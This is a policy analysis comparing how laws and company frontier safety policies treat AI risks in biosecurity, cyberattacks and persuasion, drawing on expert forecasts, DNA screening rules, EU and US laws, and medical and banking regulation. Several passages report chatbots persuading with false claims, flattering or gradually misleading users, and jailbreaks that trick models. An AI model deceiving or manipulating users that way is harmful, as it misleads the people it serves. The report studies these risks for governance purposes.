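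Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had reached that level by April 2025. The experts had associated this milestone with a fivefold increase in risk, and most of them expected it at least five years too late.

The annual risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. The experts may have raised their estimates partly because reaching the milestone early would also be a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general. The institute surveyed a different panel after o3's result, and the median was again 0.3%, though this panel included more generalists and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak.

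The estimate for safeguards comes from another scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their most advanced models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering forbidden requests), and if major economies required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The experts thus expected these measures together to remove about 90% of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

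The 0.4% estimate is encouraging, but it is a judgement about policies that nobody had tried together. It also assumes both safeguards, and the first looks unrealistic given how quickly open-weight models catch up.

### Checking forecasters against a laboratory trial

Forecasters of rare disasters almost never learn whether they were right, but Hong and colleagues' trial of AI help for laboratory novices made it possible to check a related forecast. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

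| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and virologists did worst. But the virologists' forecasts implied the smallest effect of AI among the groups shown, and this was closest to the actual effect. Perhaps they underestimated how hard laboratory work is for a beginner but understood that a chatbot would not make it much easier. The groups were small, so chance may explain some of the difference.

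Experts have erred in opposite directions, expecting AI to pass the virology test later than it did and to help novices in the laboratory too soon, so regulators can't simply assume that all dangers will arrive faster, or slower, than experts say. The panel's next forecasts may also be wrong. After seeing the result, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

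The same forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one from a laboratory accident, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had forecast the trial's results most accurately also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.01% to 0.725%.

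Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range narrowed considerably. Some of that convergence may come from learning from the trial, and some from people moving towards the group's answer, which would not make the answer more accurate.

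### Wide concern, few comparable numbers

*Generative AI for Biosciences* (Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 130 experts from universities, government, industry and policy. About 76% were concerned about AI misuse in biology, and 74% wanted new governance frameworks. This is evidence of broad support for action, but an expert who puts the annual risk at 0.01% and one who puts it at 5% could both be "concerned", and experts who want new frameworks may want incompatible ones.

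*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that expert panels on cyber risk can draw on incident data that biosecurity panels lack. It describes a SaferAI method that combines Delphi panels, simulated experts played by language models, and repeated random simulation to show how uncertain the result is. Simulated experts are inexpensive, but agreement with human experts is a weak test of their accuracy when the humans may be wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes checking estimates against real outcomes as a key unresolved problem.

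In other cyber exercises, experts give priorities rather than probabilities. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), researchers from the policy research organisation RAND and the security company Irregular asked experts which research projects matter most. The results could help a government decide how to spend money, but they can't be compared with an annual epidemic risk. For persuasion, the nearest estimates are the Delphi panel's figures for false information, disinformation and fraud, which are too broad to isolate the effect of persuasive chatbots.

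### Does disagreement show a lack of coherence?

If experts in one domain disagree more than experts in another, it is tempting to call the first domain less coherent. The Delphi results allow a rough test. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the mean, is approximately

s = √n × (width of the 95% interval) / 3.92

where n is the number of experts who answered. If everyone who claimed expertise in a category rated it, n is 84 for weapons and cyberattacks and 71 for false information. The standard deviations are then about 29 and 20 percentage points, so experts seem to disagree more about weapons and cyberattacks. But answers have more room to spread when the mean is further from zero. Divided by the means, the figures become 1.4 and 1.5, and false information looks slightly more disputed. The ranking depends on the formula, which makes this a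 poor measure of coherence.

Disagreement also depends heavily on how hard the question is. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which biorisk experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about catastrophic risk from natural pathogens, with medians of 0.85% and 1%. They differed more about other biological risks, with superforecasters generally giving lower figures. A plausible explanation is that history contains many natural epidemics and very few deliberate ones. A lack of coherence is unlikely to be the main reason, since the same people were working with the same concepts.

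Experts sometimes appear to disagree because they are answering different questions. Two experts cited in Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* estimated how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. One said tens of thousands and the other fewer than a hundred, partly because they differed on how much expertise was necessary. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a similar contrast between reports by RAND and the US National Academies, which differed greatly in how urgently they treated AI and biology but focused on different parts of the field. Both cases suggest weak coherence, because the experts had not settled what to measure.

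A better test is whether experts agree on what evidence should change their minds. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the laboratory trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, and every group raised its estimates as the imagined success rate increased. The forecasters disagreed widely about the level of risk but agreed that this evidence should raise their estimates, so by this test biosecurity forecasts are more coherent than their 200-fold range suggests.

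An equivalent test for persuasion would be to ask experts how a 10-point shift in opinion after a chatbot conversation should change their estimate of harm. If they could not agree on whether the estimate should rise or fall, that would suggest low coherence.

Even in a coherent domain, expert estimates are a poor basis for a numerical limit. If a law allowed an annual outbreak risk of 0.5%, a forecaster at the 25th percentile in Parry and colleagues' study would put the actual risk at one-hundredth of the limit, and one at the 75th percentile would put it at twice the limit. Forecast dates are no better a basis, as the virology milestone showed. Regulators would do better to ask experts which test results should trigger a review or new safeguards.

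## How current laws and company policies treat the three risks

Few laws in force in December 2026 use an AI model's test results as a trigger. Lawmakers have mostly chosen triggers that are easier to check, such as the length of a DNA order, the time since a company learned of an attack, or the computing power used to train a model. Biosecurity, cyber and persuasion each have some rules of their own, and a few broader laws apply to the most capable models regardless of how they are used.

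### Separate rules for each domain

| Rule | Tool | Who must comply | When it acts | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity: US policy on DNA synthesis screening | Standard and reporting duty, attached to federal research money | Funded researchers and the suppliers they buy from | Before the supplier ships the DNA | Review at least every four years |
| Cyber: reporting duties in the EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duty | Makers of software and connected devices | Within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw | Full review by December 2030, then every four years |
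| Persuasion: manipulation ban in the EU AI Act | Ban | Companies that supply or use the AI system | From the moment the system goes on sale | The European Commission considers changes once a year |
| Persuasion: labelling duties in the EU AI Act | Standard | AI developers, and people who publish AI-made content | When someone meets the AI or its output | Review by August 2028, then every four years |

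The review dates do not match how fast each risk is changing. Cyber is the only domain with a well-measured trend, which is very fast, but the EU need not review its cyber law in full until 2030. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held for four years, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become about 1,200 times as long. A forecast that far ahead is unreliable, which is itself a reason for earlier reviews. The manipulation ban gets a yearly check, although nobody has measured how fast persuasion is changing.

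This mismatch may be less harmful than it appears from the dates. A duty to report an attack remains useful however the attacker found the flaw, and in biosecurity, an agency can update the technical details between reviews.

### The US rules on synthetic DNA

American DNA screening began as a voluntary practice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups then wrote screening software that DNA companies could choose to use. In April 2024, the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR). A May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace that framework.

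The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The supplier checks who the customer is and runs every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a screening program verified by NIST, the US standards agency. The program reports flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier reports any concerns it cannot resolve and keeps its records for at least eight years.

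The policy also applies to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines must block any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the institution, so universities have a strong reason to check what their staff order.

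The main change from the 2024 framework is that NIST will test suppliers and their software by trying to get dangerous orders through, whereas suppliers used to vouch for their own compliance. This approach is close to the performance-based rule that the screening experiments support. NIST also maintains the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, so it can respond to new AI design tools without waiting for the four-year review.

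That flexibility depends on NIST, whose duties under the policy are subject to available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* report, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University as unsure whether the funding will arrive. NIST has little time, because the policy is being phased in over 340 days, ending in October 2027. If NIST fell behind, suppliers would still have to screen, but they would be using an increasingly outdated list.

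Scientists whom 王 quotes also point to gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could split a dangerous sequence into short orders from different companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules for machines cover only new ones, and that people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. This is probably the largest gap, because an attacker is more likely to be in that group than to hold a federal grant.

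Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. NTI, which campaigns for such a law, wants the Commerce Department to write the rules within a year and review them every two years. The biggest DNA companies also support legislation and have a commercial reason to, since it would impose the same costs on rivals that skip screening. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports on an open letter in which scientists, security experts and former White House officials also call for legislation.

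A US law could also change practice abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, predicts that Chinese companies would do so too. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, where an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. This seems a real danger here, because the regulator will need the screening companies' expertise to decide what counts as good screening.

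### The EU's deadlines for software makers

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for almost anything sold in the EU that contains software and connects to a device or network. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. The notices go to a national computer emergency team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the second notice.

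The duty falls on the manufacturer of the vulnerable product, whichever AI model the attacker used, so it also covers attacks that involve open-weight models or no AI. It is unusually easy to enforce because a regulator can compare two timestamps. But it begins only once the manufacturer has noticed attackers using the flaw. Reports also don't systematically record AI's part in attacks, so even with perfect compliance, regulators would not know how much AI had contributed to a rise in reports.

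Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027, fifteen months after the reporting duties, which is a long gap given how quickly cyber risks develop. Manufacturers will then have to assess the security risks of each product, sell it without known exploitable flaws, and normally supply security updates for at least five years. A company that finds a flaw in an open-source component will have to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. This duty could ease the repair backlog that Anthropic's project exposed, though only for components that commercial manufacturers use.

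### The EU's manipulation ban and labels

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions hold. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

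A chatbot that poses as a relative and talks a pensioner out of their savings would probably meet every condition of the ban. Political persuasion is much harder to judge. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive chatbots made many claims, some of them false. A regulator would have to decide whether the false claims amounted to a deceptive technique, whether they changed the voter's decision, and whether voting differently is a significant harm. The ban does not require intent if the effect is present, so in principle it could apply to a company that never meant its chatbot to flatter users into harmful choices, though someone would still have to prove the effect.

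It is also unclear who would notice a breach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that none of the dedicated AI regulators it recorded, including the EU's AI Office, had a stated duty to monitor compliance with a prohibition. National authorities can investigate complaints, but people don't complain about manipulation they haven't noticed.

The labelling duties require less judgement. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has had to disclose that it is one. Developers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-made text, images, audio and video. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a visible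 label unless someone has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it.

The experiments on labels suggest that these duties will help more against fake recordings than against AI-written arguments. The duties also bind the people least likely to cause trouble, since a foreign propagandist can ignore them. Platforms may still detect a propagandist's content from machine-readable marks, if the propagandist used a tool that adds them and did not remove them.

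### Rules for the whole model

The AI Act's most uniform duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.

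The EU's code of practice turns these general duties into steps. A developer that signs it must examine all four risks it lists, so manipulation goes through the same steps as weapons and cyber offence. For each one, the developer defines risk levels, tests which level its model has reached, and decides before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the code's requirement that the levels be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer whose model reaches the top level therefore has to define a higher one. The code also requires signatories to reassess their whole safety framework at least once a year.

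Developers do not have to sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but can propose its own way of doing so. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make a code apply to everyone, so the most detailed rules for models bind only the companies that sign.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, takes a lighter approach. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

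The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" treats the three domains differently. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. For weapons, the model need only give someone expert-level help. For cyberattacks, the model must act without meaningful human oversight, which excludes attacks in which a criminal directs an AI assistant through each step. The definition does not include political persuasion, although a huge fraud that a model carried out alone might qualify as theft.

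New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits address the risk that a company has a plan but doesn't follow it.

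### What companies choose to track

A *frontier safety policy* is a developer's published set of rules for testing its strongest models and adding safeguards when they reach stated capability levels. In December 2025, METR compared the policies of twelve companies. Eleven covered biological or similar weapons, eleven covered cyberattacks, and only two, from Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA, covered persuasion or manipulation. This is some of the clearest evidence that the domains differ in coherence, although companies may also leave out persuasion because limits on it could affect ordinary products.

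| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps people with low to medium resources do additional harm on a severe scale | Significantly helps someone with a basic technical background obtain and use a weapon |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI | No date or tool stated in the threshold |
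| Cyber | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, without a formal threshold |
| Persuasion | Removed | Added | Left out |

Even in biosecurity, where the three companies agree on the question, they could reach different answers, mainly because they may choose different comparisons. OpenAI's definition uses a fixed 2021 baseline, which would make Reflection's comparison of its new model with Kimi K3 irrelevant, because both models came out long after that year. A fixed baseline stops a company from arguing that its model adds nothing because rivals are already dangerous. But over time it becomes less useful for judging what withholding one more model would achieve.

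OpenAI had tracked persuasion since 2023 and rated some of its models medium risk. Its April 2025 policy introduced five conditions for tracking a capability. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It concluded that persuasion did not meet the conditions and would instead deal with it through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations.

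That reasoning is consistent, because a chatbot that shifts opinions by a few points does not kill thousands of people. But it makes severity the test for whether a company studies a risk, which works poorly for harms that are small for each person but affect many people. It also shifts work on the risk from before a model's release to afterward. Investigators can ban an account that runs a propaganda campaign, but they have no account to ban when an ordinary chatbot gradually misleads its own users.

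Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. It said the change built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. One company had dropped the risk because it did not fit a definition of severe harm, while DeepMind added it because researchers had made progress in testing for it. Anthropic made no commitments about persuasion, explaining that it did not yet understand the risk well enough. The three companies had much the same evidence and sell similar products, so they seem to disagree about what should count as a serious harm.

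The EU code partly fills this gap. OpenAI signed it within months of dropping persuasion from its own policy, so it must still assess harmful manipulation for models it offers in Europe. But the code focuses on manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, which leaves out much of the harm a chatbot might do to one vulnerable user.

Voluntary policies are easy to revise. All twelve that METR examined describe how the company will update them. A company can change its policy within weeks if it finds a new danger, but it can weaken the policy just as quickly. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell short. Both companies could argue that pausing alone achieves little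 while others continue. A law that applied to every developer would address that argument but take longer to revise.

### Counting the rules in twenty jurisdictions

Individual laws may give a misleading picture of what governments usually do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers twenty jurisdictions with no leading AI developer of their own, including the EU, the UK, India, Brazil and Kenya. From June to July 2026, five researchers searched official sources, used AI to help extract provisions, and had outside experts check the results. They looked for four kinds of provision: duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to test models, prohibitions together with ways to detect breaches, and duties to report serious incidents.

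The 101 relevant instruments found included strategies, guidance and unpassed bills as well as laws. Twenty-five were sectoral and contained 97 of the 382 provisions. Only 22% of all provisions were in binding law.

Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. In the EU, Brazil, the UK and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety or human rights. Most government bans on AI therefore cover areas that company policies tend to leave out. Nearly every company tracks CBRN and cyber risks, which almost none of the bans address.

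Governments do not seem to match tools to coherence, since they started with bans on manipulation, the least settled of the three subjects. The study offers a simpler explanation, which is that bans were mostly added where criminal or online safety laws already existed. An existing election law is easy to extend to deepfakes, but few countries had a law on dangerous capabilities in software. The zero for offensive cyber also understates how much the law covers, because hacking is already a crime in most countries, whatever tool the hacker uses, and the researchers left out general laws that do not address AI. They also left out defence and national security, where some of the rules on weapons may be.

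Testing provisions are common but weak. The study counted 136 provisions on testing or verification, six of them in binding law. Ninety allowed or required self-assessment, and 30 involved an independent party. Most specified a kind of test but not what result would count as a failure. Only two provisions, one in the EU code and one in the UK, called for tests of human uplift, the measure biosecurity researchers most agree on.

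Incident reporting requirements are even weaker. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own for serious AI incidents, and 19 of the 27 reporting provisions stated no penalty for failing to report. Outside the EU, no law in force required a model's developer to report a serious incident. Many countries instead handle AI incidents through older reporting systems for data breaches, financial crime or cyberattacks. This saves time because the regulator already knows the companies, but an AI failure may not trigger a report if it causes no data breach, suspicious payment or service outage.

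These counts measure how much governments have written and don't measure how much harm the rules have prevented. The researchers treated each section of a document as one provision, so a long guidance note can count for more than a short but strict law. They also did not check whether anyone obeys or enforces the rules. In Japan, for example, a local expert told them that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, although it has no legal force.

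### US federal documents and expert concern

That study does not cover the United States. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. A language model scored each document on 24 kinds of risk and 14 economic sectors, giving one point for no mention, two for a brief mention and three for detailed measures. The researchers then compared the scores with the 272-expert Delphi panel's ratings of how vulnerable each sector was to each risk.

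| Risk category | Documents that mention it | Share of those with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in AI systems' own security | 332 | 22% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 39% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 130 | 38% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 43% |

Persuasion gets considerable attention by this count, since the two categories closest to it each appear in more documents than the category covering cyberattacks and weapons. But the categories do not match the three domains well. Cyberattacks and biological weapons share a category, so the data cannot show which of them gets more attention, and disinformation shares a category with surveillance.

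To compare sectors, Hung and colleagues calculated an attention gap for each pair of sector and risk:

gap = (v − 1)/4 − s

Here v is the experts' rating from 1 to 5, and s is the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, experts gave finance a typical rating of 5 for fraud and scams, but only 20% of the documents on that risk mention finance. The top rating counts as 1, so the gap is roughly 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Across all risks, finance had the largest gap of any sector. When the researchers also accounted for how detailed the documents were, finance and health care had the two largest gaps. Public administration, which experts considered less vulnerable, appeared in more than half of the documents in every broad area of risk.

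A large gap does not mean that a sector lacks protection. The fraud gap would reach zero only if every federal document about AI fraud mentioned finance, which is not a sensible goal. Banks must also follow many general fraud laws, and the archive behind the study mostly excludes laws that are not specifically about AI. As Hung and colleagues acknowledge, the gaps are useful for deciding where to look next. Showing whether bank customers are safer would require evidence about losses.

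The study also shows that several of the enacted documents took more than a year to go from proposal to law. The slowest example took 664 days, but it was a law on flood forecasting that mentions AI only as a research priority, so it is weak evidence of how fast Congress would act in an emergency.

### One set of rules or three?

Supporters of uniform rules point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every product built on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* says regulators cannot see all of these capabilities by looking at any single use. A bank regulator can examine a bank's chatbot but has no reason to ask whether the underlying model could also help someone grow a pathogen. If each domain has its own rules, a risk that belongs to none of them may go unexamined. OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion shows how this can happen, and a uniform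 rule like the one in the EU code can prevent it.

Of the 97 sectoral provisions in the study, only 25 apply to companies that provide AI, and just four involve examining the model itself, none of them enforceable. The sectoral rules with real force apply to organisations that regulators already supervised, such as banks. No jurisdiction had given any body the job of combining reports from different developers and sectors, so a fault that appeared in several models at once could look like a series of unrelated incidents.

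Defenders of separate rules can reply that uniform rules for models also leave gaps, because they do nothing about an attacker who uses an open-weight model already in circulation, or no AI at all. DNA screening and software repairs work against both kinds of attacker. Separate rules can also cover developers, because a government could write one testing duty for biological risks and another for cyber risks, each with its own specialists. Supporters of uniform rules would answer that this duplicates a lot of work, since secure storage, incident reporting and whistleblower protection are much the same in every domain.

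The main complaint against uniform duties is that they are too vague to test. California requires a developer to describe its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but does not specify where to set them. A company could set a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, publish it and still comply with the law. Yearly audits like those in Illinois would help only in part, because an auditor can more easily check whether a company followed its framework than whether the framework was any good.

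Supporters reply that a uniform duty can contain separate tests, as the EU code does by requiring measurable levels for each of its four risks. They also argue that publication lets outsiders compare companies and embarrass those that lag behind. METR's comparison shows that this is possible, but it is less clear that a company will change its policy because a research group has noticed a gap. Critics can respond that the code still lets each developer choose its own levels, so two companies could call their manipulation risk acceptable based on entirely different tests.

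Rules for a single domain can be as vague as rules covering all three risks. The EU's manipulation ban covers only one kind of harm, but its terms "significant harm" and "informed decision" are far more open to dispute than a 24-hour reporting deadline or a minimum DNA length. Everyone can agree when a day has passed, but people disagree about what manipulation is, and they would disagree just as much if the same words appeared in a broader law.

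The two camps also disagree about what governments without a leading AI developer can achieve. Anton Leicht, whose work the twenty-jurisdiction study discusses, argues that such countries cannot realistically constrain American developers and should regulate how people use the models instead. Another argument is that strict European rules need not make models safer elsewhere, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and provide more paperwork in Europe. The opposing view is that the EU code's safety measures change the model itself, and that building a separate model for each market would cost too much. This view seems more plausible for removing dangerous material from training data than for request filters, which a company can switch on in one country and off in another.

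## How AI rules in medicine, banking, hiring and driving have worked

Most laws on AI's biosecurity, cyber and persuasion risks are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent harm. US regulators in four other fields have supervised AI, or statistical software much like it, for longer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which AI medical devices companies may sell. Bank examiners review how banks manage the models they use for lending and other decisions. New York City makes employers publish audits of their hiring software, and the road safety agency NHTSA collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. Each regime uses a different tool, so their records offer some evidence of how well the tools work when technology changes quickly and measurement is poor.

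### Clearing medical devices

The FDA clears most AI devices through a route called 510(k). The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, but it does not have to run a new trial on patients. A scan reader from 2025 may rely on its similarity to one from 2021, which relied on one from 2017, although nobody rigorously tested any of them on patients.

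In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, but only three to a trial that measured patient outcomes, such as death or return to hospital. They relied on links in the FDA's summaries, so they probably missed some trials. But even if they found only one outcome trial in ten, about 2% of devices would have had one.

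In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 AI-enabled devices. Such a study may show that software spots tumours on stored scans without showing that using it helps patients live longer.

Recalls are the main public sign that a device went wrong after reaching hospitals. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recall events, of which one device could have several, came within a year of clearance. That is roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Only 3.4% of the 950 devices had a recall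 in their first year.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. At that ratio, a 4% recall rate for devices with reported validation would mean a rate of about 10% for those without it.

Ren and colleagues found a weaker link between lacking a clinical study and being recalled, although they studied largely the same devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Part of this gap may come from hardware, because manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of software sold on its own. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical product combining software with equipment had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year if it had no study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. The uncertainty ranges around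 these two estimates overlap almost entirely.

Neither study shows that compulsory trials would prevent recalls, since companies that run trials may build better devices anyway. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell more units, so more users can find faults.

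### Approving updates in advance

The FDA clears a particular version of a device, so a company that retrains its software on new data may need a new application. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA approve a range of later updates together with the original product. According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, the company lists the changes it may make, sets out how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. If an update stays within the plan and passes its tests, the company can release it without applying again. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that some changes still require a new application.

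The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, have updated it in this way. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and correctly ruling it out. The makers kept the test patients separate from the training data. They also had to check that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

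Keeping the original targets matters because small losses can add up. Suppose a plan allowed each update to lower the share of sick patients a device detects by up to two percentage points. After five updates, a device that once detected 95% of them could detect only 85%, even though every update had passed.

Few companies use these plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found such plans in 28 of the 168 devices (16.7%) that the FDA authorised in 2024. Some makers may not intend to update their software, and others may not be able to describe future changes precisely enough. Neither recall study compared devices with and without a plan, so they offer no evidence on whether the plans make updates safer.

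Predetermined change control plans let companies update devices quickly, but the FDA took years to settle the policy. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* traces the policy from a discussion paper in 2019 through an action plan in 2021 to final guidance in 2024. The number of authorised AI devices rose from fewer than 100 in 2018 to over 1,247 by mid-2025. The FDA published another version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

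Regulation of generative AI, which produces text or images, is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments in response. If final guidance took as long as it did for change control plans, it would arrive in 2031.

### Fifteen years of guidance on bank models

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance on the risk that such models are wrong or that staff misuse them. In April 2026 it and two other banking agencies replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

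A bank that follows the guidance lists its models and judges each one's importance by how much business depends on it and what the bank uses it for. Developers state the model's purpose and test it. Independent experts with enough authority to get changes made then look for mistakes, a practice called "effective challenge". The bank normally validates a model before using it. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what happens, and adjusts or rebuilds the model if the two diverge.

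Suppose a model predicts that 2,000 of 100,000 borrowers will default, and 3,000 do. The bank can see within about a year that something is wrong, but it still has to work out whether the model was badly built or the economy changed.

This is a management-based approach, because each bank chooses its own methods. It is weaker than the planning duties for food processors and chemical plants, since the guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it can apply to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models.

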